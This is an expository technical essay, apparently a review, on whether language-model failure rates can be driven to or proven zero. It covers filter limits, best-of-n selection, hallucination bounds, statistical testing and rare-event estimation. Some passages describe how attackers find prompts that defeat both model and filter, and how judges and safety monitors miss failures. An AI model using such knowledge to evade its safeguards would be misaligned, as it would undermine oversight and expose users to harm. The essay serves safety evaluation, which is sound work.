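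For the same reason, a second filter adds little if it looks for the same signs as the first. Attackers also make the model's and the filter's failures correlated by searching for prompts on which both fail. In experiments by Dutt and colleagues, the rate of harmful outputs stayed above zero even with a layered filter that combined pattern detection, checks for step-by-step instructions, checks on refusals and self-critique.

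### What the bounded-filtering theorems establish

The residual-harm proposition of Dutt and colleagues holds only if the filter has to return one of the answers it sampled. Two theorems on the difficulty of filtering support the proposition, but both have only proof sketches.

The first theorem assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Dutt and colleagues construct a model whose answers are harmful only if they meet a condition π and contain a bit that matches the output of a function with a secret key. Without the key, an efficient filter can't predict the matching bit better than by guessing. They prove that the output of any efficient filter that treats the model as a black box differs by at least a constant ε₀ from the output of the ideal eliminator, which deletes every harmful answer and nothing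 else. The difference is measured as total variation distance, averaged over prompts.

The theorem limits how closely a filter can match the ideal, not how much harm it can remove. A filter that always refuses removes all the harm but is very far from the ideal. A filter that can check π can do something milder and delete only the answers that meet π. If 2% of answers meet π and half of those are harmful, this brings the harm to zero but also deletes harmless answers that make up 1% of the total. The proof sketch is therefore wrong to assert that no efficient filter could reduce the harm at all if the secret function were truly random. The theorem's conclusion can still be right, because this filter also misses the ideal by deleting harmless answers. An exact zero is then possible even in a case constructed to defeat filters, but with some loss of usefulness.

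The other theorem concerns filters that learn only through statistical queries, which return averages over many outputs. According to the theorem, for some class of harmful events and some distribution of prompts, the harm remaining after q queries is at least a constant times d/q. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can divide into harmful and harmless in every possible way. This bound tends to zero as the number of queries grows, and Dutt and colleagues give no value for the constant. In their proof sketch, they also derive an error of order q/d, which would grow with the number of queries and so contradicts the theorem. Always refusing is a counterexample to this theorem too.

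### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, the system samples n answers and returns the one that a judge scores highest. If each answer independently fails with probability p and the judge is ideal, the failure probability is pⁿ, the same as for a perfect filter that must return one of its samples. It drops to zero if the system instead refuses whenever all n answers are bad.

The power n applies to each prompt's failure probability separately. With n = 2, model A's average failure probability falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². Model B's stays at 10⁻⁶, because every answer it gives to its bad prompts is a failure. The method fails in the same way on the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

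Real judges make mistakes, and selection seeks those mistakes out. Let p be 1%, and let one failure in a hundred be an answer that the judge prefers to every acceptable one. The chance that a sample is one of these disguised failures is s = 10⁻⁴. The judge correctly ranks all other failures last. The system then returns a failure if at least one sample is disguised, or if all n are ordinary failures:

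1 − (1 − s)ⁿ + (p − s)ⁿ

| Samples | Ideal judge | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 10⁻³² | 0.16% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 9.5% |

Two samples are the best choice for this judge, and a hundred are no safer than one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) discusses this effect as overoptimisation. It also gives a known limit on how far selection can move the output distribution. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − 1 + 1/n, or about 3.2 for 64 samples. Selection also can't make any single answer more than n times as likely, because the judge can only pick an answer that appears among the n samples.

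Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n sampling, which draws the final answer at random from the n candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely. They found that it reduces overoptimisation, particularly when the judge is poor. But it can't reduce the failure probability to zero, because it sometimes returns an answer the judge correctly ranked last.

### A guarantee with probability one

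Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, get their zero from an infinite penalty. They leave the model's parameters alone and change how the system picks tokens. A separate cost model assigns each step of the answer a safety cost of zero or more. The answer starts with a budget z₀ = d, and the system keeps track of what remains:

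zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Here cₜ is the cost of step t and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. If the budget runs out, the cost of the answer becomes infinite.

If a policy (a rule for choosing tokens) exceeds the budget with probability q, its average cost includes q times infinity, which is infinite for any q above zero, even 10⁻³⁰⁰. So if the average cost is finite, q must be exactly zero. The theorem is that if an optimal policy with finite cost exists, it stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The paper also describes this as a probability "approaching one", which is a weaker claim. An infinite reward gap likewise makes the failure probability exactly zero in KL-penalised training.

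The theorem gives no guarantee for a prompt to which every possible answer exceeds the budget. It also describes an ideal policy under an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, while the working algorithm, InferenceGuard, uses a large finite penalty. If that penalty is 1,000, a policy that exceeds the budget once in a million answers loses an average of 0.001 per answer. It would still score higher overall than a policy that never exceeds the budget if doing so raised its average task score by 0.01. InferenceGuard samples several continuations, keeps the most promising and repeats. One version uses a small trained network to predict whether a partial answer will stay within the budget. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a correct selection rule doesn't settle how many samples it takes to find a safe answer.

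In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. About 9% of Alpaca's answers therefore exceeded the budget, which the theorem's ideal policy would never do.

In these results, an answer is "safe" if a cost model from earlier work on safe RLHF gives it a total cost of at most 10. The same cost model guided the search and scored the answers, so a harmful answer to which it gives a low cost would pass both the search and the scoring. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work.

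### False statements and the option of declining

The best-developed numerical lower bound on a failure rate concerns false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The training data are n true statements of this kind, and M is the share of them that appear exactly once. By a classical result in statistics, M is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source isn't in the training data.

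A calibrated model, in their sense, matches its source in the following way. Group all statements by the probability that the model gives them, and within each group the model's total probability equals the source's. Such a model has to put about as much probability on unseen statements as the source does. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all that probability goes to falsehoods. With F as an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the facts and the training data:

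hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3F/δ − √(6 · ln(6/δ) / n)

For a calibrated model with M = 20%, a million training statements, one true statement per million false ones and δ = 1%, the guaranteed rate is 19.3%. For birthdays, with one true date for every 364 false ones, the term 3F/δ alone is 0.82, so the bound is useless.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repair this, and they add prompts and the answer "I don't know". Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let E be the number of false statements and V the number of valid ones, and mix true statements from the source with random falsehoods, half and half. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If it is wrong on a share e of the mixture, then without prompts

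failure probability ≥ 2e − V/E − miscalibration

Miscalibration now means only the difference between the model's total probability above the threshold and the source's. The quantity 2e is the share of falsehoods that the classifier accepts plus the source's total probability on the truths it rejects. Each accepted falsehood has a model probability above 1/E, so their combined probability is at least the share accepted. Below the threshold, the model's total probability differs from the source's by the miscalibration. Valid statements can contribute at most V/E to that total, so falsehoods must make up the rest.

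For arbitrary facts, this leads to a bound on the average failure probability, with both the question and the answer random. Let S be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N, and let E now be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With at least 99% probability,

failure probability ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 · ln N)/√N − miscalibration

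In the birthday example, with S = 20% and N = 100 million, a calibrated model gives a false date at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can keep the rate to at most 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound is close to the best achievable rate. With only 100,000 examples, the square-root term is 0.33, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

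A model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements. If one training answer in ten is "I don't know", the model's miscalibration is 90%, which makes the lower bound on its error rate negative, so the bound doesn't require any errors. Miscalibration here means a departure from the frequencies in the training text and doesn't imply overconfidence. Preference training can move a model away from those frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

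But giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to reach zero. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that makes statements absent from its training data hallucinates with high probability, calibrated or not. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model puts 5% of its probability on unseen statements and one in a million of those is true, practically the whole 5% is false, however large the training set. The assumption is reasonable for facts like someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a system can work out a sum it has never seen. The framework also defines a "fact" as any statement the source can produce, even a false one.

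To avoid false statements entirely, a model has to decline whenever it can neither recall nor work out the answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies the remaining problem of coverage, or how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Coverage can be low in practice. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), small models that had learned from labelled examples when to abstain answered only about 15% to 50% of the questions in a 700-question test.

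Common tests also discourage models from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give credit only for correct answers, so guessing never scores worse than declining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2), and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Even a model that followed this rule perfectly could get up to a quarter of its answers wrong if its confidence was just above the threshold, and only t = 1 would rule out errors.

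Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest of those questions are ones it declined or answered in part. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If a model got 60% of the questions right, a rate of 4% would mean false answers to 1.6% of all questions, and a rate of 59% would mean 23.6%.

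The floor for calibrated models doesn't explain differences of this size. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. A 41-point drop with little new knowledge suggests that the newer model guesses less readily. These figures predate version 1.1, which removed the easiest questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.

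### Zero under a stated definition

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero on this test. Kalai and colleagues assume that "I don't know" is a valid answer, so under their definition its failure probability would also be zero. If declining counted as a failure, as it would for a nurse who needs the dose of an antidote, that probability would be 1.

The same dependence affects the definition of harm. Let H be the event that an answer is harmful by the standard people care about, and let G be the event that it breaks the formal rule, such as a cost above 10 or a text outside the approved list. In general,

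P(H) = P(H and G) + P(H and not G)

A procedure that makes P(G) exactly zero removes the first term but can leave the second, the probability of harmful answers that the rule allows, as large as before. The second term can even grow if the system replaces answers that break the rule with harmful ones that don't. Testing with the same rule can't detect these harmful answers, because none of them break it. Estimating P(H) therefore requires a separate judgement of harm for the answers that the rule allows.

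## What failure-free tests show about a failure rate

A model with a failure probability of one in ten million passes a test of 100,000 sampled answers 99% of the time, and a model that can never fail always passes. Evaluators who find no failures therefore can't tell the two apart, but they can easily calculate which higher failure rates the result rules out.

### The rule of three

Let each trial consist of one prompt drawn from some distribution and one sampled answer, and suppose that every trial fails independently with the same probability p. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this to 5% and take logarithms:

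n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

| Upper bound on the rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at one trial a second |
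|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Running trials in parallel shortens the time but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. For a service that handles a billion queries a day, the trials in the last row equal three days of its entire traffic.

The result is an upper bound, not an estimate. After a million clean trials, the rate could be zero, or it could be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. The 95% confidence level also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If a laboratory tested only models with failure rates above the bound, any model that passed by chance would still have a rate above it. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires assumptions about how plausible different rates were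 before the test.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, apply the same formula to models that reproduce passages from their training data. If a model produces a passage 1% of the time, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measuring a rate takes far more samples than seeing one occurrence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that plain sampling needs about ten million answers to estimate a rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error one-tenth that size, whereas 300,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Other methods can estimate small rates with fewer trials.

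### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago, because the usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

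They also examine two ways around this. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate from that trend. For six programs from an earlier experiment, they calculate that finding just the last bug that must be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred-year test would probably still show no joint failures, so it wouldn't reveal that assuming independence had made the estimate a thousand times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together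 much more often than independence predicts.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure drops to 16 days. Language models can be tested in parallel, but answering a test query takes about as much computation as answering a customer's. A developer who wants to test on the scale of a service with a billion daily queries therefore has to pay for roughly as much computation as the service itself uses.

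Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. For an assessor who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

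t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failing, so an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An assessor can claim more only by starting with a stronger belief in the system's reliability. In one example, testers who have a thousand failure-free hours to support a median time to failure of a million hours essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

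A good record in development doesn't provide such a belief either. If a method has produced ten successes out of ten, an assessor who began with no opinion about it should give the next product an 11/12 probability of success. Fixing a fault provides limited reassurance, because the fix may introduce a new one, and only another long failure-free run can show that it didn't. A developer who finds a failure in a language model, retrains the model and continues the test therefore can't simply add the old failure-free trials to the new ones.

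In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their argument and thought it still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt towards whether the test equipment and the judgement of each result could be trusted. How low a claim can go depends on the system and on the evidence assessors can collect. Their earlier paper is commonly read as saying that nobody can ever support a claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they replied that they had proposed no such universal limit.

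### A system that may be perfect

A theorem that the failure rate is above zero doesn't change the upper bound given by the rule of three. After a million trials without a failure, the rule gives a range from zero to three in a million, and the theorem excludes only zero itself. The theorem matters to an assessor who thought the rate might be exactly zero.

Such an assessor may be reasonable. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers may have designed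 it without faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. The assessor expresses uncertainty as a probability that the system is imperfect.

This lets assessors multiply two small numbers legitimately. They can't multiply the failure rates of two fallible systems, since a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Imperfection, however, is a property of the whole system and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If the assessor pessimistically assumes that an imperfect secondary system fails whenever the primary one does, then for known values of both probabilities

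P(both fail) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(secondary is imperfect)

With a failure rate of 10⁻³ and a 1% chance of imperfection, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby add another 10⁻⁵ for causes that could affect both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements, and arrive at about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

A language model with a softmax and plain sampling can't be the possibly perfect part if the failure is some text it could write, but a small program that blocks one exactly defined action might be. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 10,000, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the program blocking such payments has any flaw. The probability that a forbidden payment goes through in a given task is then at most one in a million, and no theorem about the model changes the 1%. This bound averages over a 99% chance that no forbidden payment ever gets through and a 1% chance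 that all of them might. A single observed failure of the program would show that it is flawed and that the second case applies.

### One million clean trials and a billion more

Suppose a system has passed a million trials and the developer wants to know the chance that it will handle a further billion queries without a failure. Let f(q) be the prior density of the failure rate q. With n clean trials behind and N queries ahead, the chance is

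∫ (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᴺ f(q) dq ÷ ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ f(q) dq

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the integrals are 1/(n + N + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the chance is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1) = 1,000,001 / 1,001,000,001 ≈ 0.1%

This is practically the formula of Littlewood and Strigini again, with trials in place of hours.

Now let the assessor give a prior probability of 50% to a rate of exactly zero and spread the other 50% evenly as before. A system with a rate of zero passes everything, so the chance becomes

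(½ + ½ · 1/(n + N + 1)) ÷ (½ + ½ · 1/(n + 1)) ≈ 99.9999%

The trials are the same, but the predicted outcome has changed from near-certain failure to near-certain success. Under the uniform prior, a million trials had a one-in-a-million chance of producing no failures, whereas a perfect system was certain to produce none. Bayes' rule therefore moves the odds that the system is perfect from even to a million to one in favour.

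That 99.9999% is suspect because the alternative to perfection was a system that fails half the time on average, which is easy to rule out. For this reason, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent pessimism of the uniform prior deceptive and propose conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only the probability of perfection, and the calculation distributes the remaining probability over possible failure rates in whichever way gives the most pessimistic prediction.

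They prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. In this example the rate is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, at which a system would pass a million trials 99% of the time but almost surely fail within a billion. The chance of a billion queries without failure is then only 50.2%, so a million clean trials have added almost nothing to the initial 50%. The trials provide more assurance over fewer queries. For a further million, the worst-case chance of no failure is 83%.

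Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, apply this approach to the probability of perfection itself. In the worst case, a failure-free run of any length doesn't raise that probability, because a tiny failure rate explains the run just as well. They therefore ask assessors to discard unreasonable priors before seeing any test results.

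Suppose next that a valid theorem shows the rate is never zero. The assessor then has to reassign the 50% prior probability of a zero rate. If it goes to the uniform distribution, the chance of a billion queries without failure drops from 99.9999% to 0.1%. The conservative figure of 50.2% no longer holds either, because almost all of it was the prior probability of a zero rate.

### The reply: almost zero will do

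The theorem excludes zero, but it gives the assessor no reason to move the 50% to the uniform distribution. The assessor could instead put it on a rate of 10⁻²⁰. A system with that rate has a chance of about 10⁻¹¹ of failing at least once in a billion queries, so the prediction falls by one part in a hundred billion and is still 99.9999%.

For safety-critical software, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replace perfection, a failure rate of zero, with quasi-perfection, a rate so low that the system, or a whole fleet of them, would probably never fail in its lifetime. Strigini and Povyakalo had already suggested something similar, because nobody can establish that even a successful old product was perfect. A proof that the rate is above zero does not contradict a claim of quasi-perfection.

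Priors that favour no particular rate also show that the prediction depends heavily on how much probability the assessor gives to very small rates, and hardly at all on whether zero is one of them. Suppose the assessor gives every factor of ten between 10⁻²⁰ and 1 the same probability. After a million trials without a failure, the chance of a billion more without one is about 78%. If the range starts at 10⁻¹² instead, the chance is about 48%. Neither prior includes zero, yet both give chances hundreds of times higher than the uniform prior did.

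This reply is right about the arithmetic, but the assessor still needs a reason to believe that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻²⁰. For a hard-wired shutdown system, the reason is that the design is simple and people have checked all of it. There are comparable reasons to believe that some language model failures are this rare, such as those that require twenty wildly improbable words in a row. There is no such argument for fluent, harmful instructions that the model learned in pretraining. A proof that the rate is at least 10⁻²⁴ doesn't provide one, because the rate could still be 10⁻³.

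The theorem rules out one possible justification for high confidence, that the model is correct by design and can't fail, though hardly anyone was offering it for current language models. Anyone who wants to remain highly confident has to justify a very small failure rate in some other way.

### How large a floor would change a decision

If a proof shows that the rate is at least r, no prior and no amount of clean testing can raise the chance of N independent queries without failure above (1 − r)ᴺ. For a billion queries the ceiling is as follows:

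| Proved floor on the rate | Highest possible chance of a billion queries without failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.999999999% |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 99% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 90% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 37% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.005% |

A developer who requires a 99% chance of no failures would have to change plans if the floor were above 10⁻¹¹. In general, the threshold is about (1 − C)/N, where C is the required confidence and N is the number of uses. Zhao and colleagues give the corresponding rates for protection systems that respond to few demands: about 10⁻⁴ for a lifetime of 100 demands, 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000. A floor of 10⁻⁷ would therefore not matter for a reactor's shutdown system, but it would force a chatbot's developer to change plans if a single failure were intolerable.

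Whether the floor from KL-penalised training rules out the developer's target of a 99% chance of no failures depends on D/λ. Suppose the reference model fails 1% of the time on each of a billion prompts. At D/λ = 10, the floor is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per prompt, so getting through all of them without a failure is practically impossible. At D/λ = 20, the chance of no failures is at most 98%, just short of the target. At D/λ = 30, the floor allows the chance of at least one failure in the billion prompts to be as low as one in a million, so it no longer constrains the decision, although the actual failure rate may be much higher than the floor.

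The comparison is simpler when a developer will tolerate some failures, as most will. If a service can accept ten failures in a billion daily queries, its limit is 10⁻⁸. A proved floor above 10⁻⁸ would make testing pointless, because the model couldn't meet the limit and the developer would have to change the training, add a safeguard or accept more failures. If the floor is below 10⁻⁸, the developer needs tests to bring the upper bound down to the limit, which takes 300 million trials without a failure.

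A numerical lower bound on the failure rate can also expose a faulty test. If theory puts the rate at 10⁻⁵ or more, a million trials should produce at least ten failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. A test with no failures is therefore reason to suspect the judge, the prompts or the theorem's assumptions.

Software engineers have looked for a different kind of minimum failure rate, one that applies only if the program has a fault. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) studies testability, roughly the probability that a faulty program fails under test. High testability makes clean tests much more informative. Suppose a program has a 50% prior probability of being perfect, and otherwise has a failure rate of at least 1 in 100,000. After a million clean trials, the probability of perfection is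 at least 99.995%, because the assumption excludes failure rates just above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that one usually can't demonstrate such a gap. The theorems rule out perfection for a softmax model anyway, but it could be realistic for a simple blocking program.

### What the trials have to be like

All these calculations treat each trial as an independent draw. Suppose evaluators write 1,000 prompts and sample 1,000 answers to each. If the model resembles model A, with the same small failure probability on every prompt, these count as a million trials and the bound is three in a million. If it resembles model B, which always fails on a narrow class of prompts, repeated answers to the same prompt add no information. The test then has only 1,000 trials, and up to 0.3% of prompts could belong to the class. Since evaluators don't know beforehand which kind of model they have,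 a million different prompts with one answer each make a much more reliable test.

The prompts also have to come from the distribution the model will face. If some kind of request makes up 1% of real traffic and is missing from the test, the model could fail on all of it, and no number of clean trials will bring the bound on the overall rate below 1%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they tested gpt-oss-20b on variants of a word problem about juggling balls, where 82% of its failures involved one fraction, 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have missed most of the failures. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, who choose their prompts after the test.

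Finally, a test can only count the failures that its judge, whether a person or a program, recognises. If the judge misses a share m of failures at random, a test of n trials with no detected failures gives a bound of 3/(n · (1 − m)). With a million trials, a judge that misses 90% of failures therefore raises the bound from three in a million to three in 100,000. Evaluators can check the judge on known failures. If it detects all of 300, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1%, provided that the known failures resemble the ones the model produces.

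A judge that can't recognise one kind of failure is worse, because more trials can't compensate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judge has this flaw. If it does, the test was bound to come out clean, and the assessor knows no more about the failure rate than before. Even a trillion clean trials therefore leave almost all of that 1% in place. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing credible down to a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴, provided the test inputs have exactly the same probabilities as in real operation and the method of judging the results is sound.

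## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ to within a tenth of its value takes about a hundred billion answers with plain sampling. Rare-event estimation can use far fewer by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Every such method relies on some assumption about where the failures are. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate is often far too low, and the output contains no sign of the error.

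Some methods estimate the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt, and others estimate how often randomly drawn prompts lead to a failure. A developer who knows that one prompt fails once in ten million samples still doesn't know how often users send prompts like it.

### Rare outputs in very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in models with one, two and four layers. The models always output their highest-scoring token, so only the prompt was random. Prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, and the "failure" was one particular next token. To measure the true rates, they ran 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, for each model and distribution. They then tested their methods on tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing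 each method only 65,536 runs, too few to expect one occurrence by plain sampling. The measured rates are imprecise at the bottom of this range, because a token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

One group of methods searches for prompts that produce the token and corrects the estimate for the search. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such a prompt. Its main version records the model's internal activations on n ordinary prompts, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different prompts. This gives n² artificial activations, some of which may produce the token even though none of the n prompts did. The method treats the two parts as independent, although being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that they are.

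Searching worked better than extrapolation overall, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because the search is at least as hard as finding an adversarial prompt. If the search finds no such prompt, it will probably return an estimate of zero.

To compare methods, they scored an estimate p̂ of a true rate p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. At a factor of a hundred, the penalties are 94 and 3.6. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, so before scoring, each method's estimates were adjusted using a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody evaluating a real system has.

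*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains why underestimates of a failure rate may deserve a heavier penalty than overestimates. An underestimate can hide a real failure mode, while an overestimate causes false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place. A service with a billion daily queries and a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ averages ten failures a day. Its developer would prepare for one a day if they believed the rate was 10⁻⁹, and for a hundred if they believed it was 10⁻⁷.

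Their own score makes this preference adjustable:

∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both about equally, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. The choice of α changes which method scores better. On the original benchmark, recombining activations tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It scored better than a newer method by Parulekar and Liu at α = 2, but worse at α = 1.5 on two of the three models. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters before choosing an estimator.

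### Asking the same question ten thousand times

The simplest method for a fixed prompt is to sample the model's response many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did this for five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark without any jailbreak wording. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

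| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are shares of requests, not of answers. A request counts in the last column whether the model complied once or nine thousand times.

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would score 63% in the last column. Olmo-3-7B scored 17.9%, which suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If false alarms were spread evenly over requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. That rate would explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, though the judge could be less accurate on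 Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

### Sampling from an altered model

Ten thousand samples per prompt is a lot to pay for a routine test, and it still misses most failures much rarer than 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling instead draws answers from an altered model that fails more often. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the altered one, with B(y) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

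p(x) = Σ P(y) · B(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y) / Q(y)] · B(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's answers. An evaluator can therefore sample k answers from the altered model and compute

p̂ = (1/k) · Σ B(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

The estimator weights each failure by P/Q, which is small if the altered model made that failure much more likely. It is unbiased, meaning the expected value of p̂ is p(x), provided that Q(y) is above zero for every failure the original model can produce. The sum omits any failure with Q(y) = 0.

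Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, the altered model fails half the time, and each specific failure is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model. Of 500 answers sampled from the altered model, about 250 are failures with a weight of 1/5,000 each, so the estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000 = 10⁻⁴, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that. Plain sampling from the original model would need five million answers for the same precision, and with 500 it would find no failures 95% of the time.

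In practice an altered model makes some failures much more likely than others, so the weights vary and the reduction in samples is smaller. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimated probabilities on the order of 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and its method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers.

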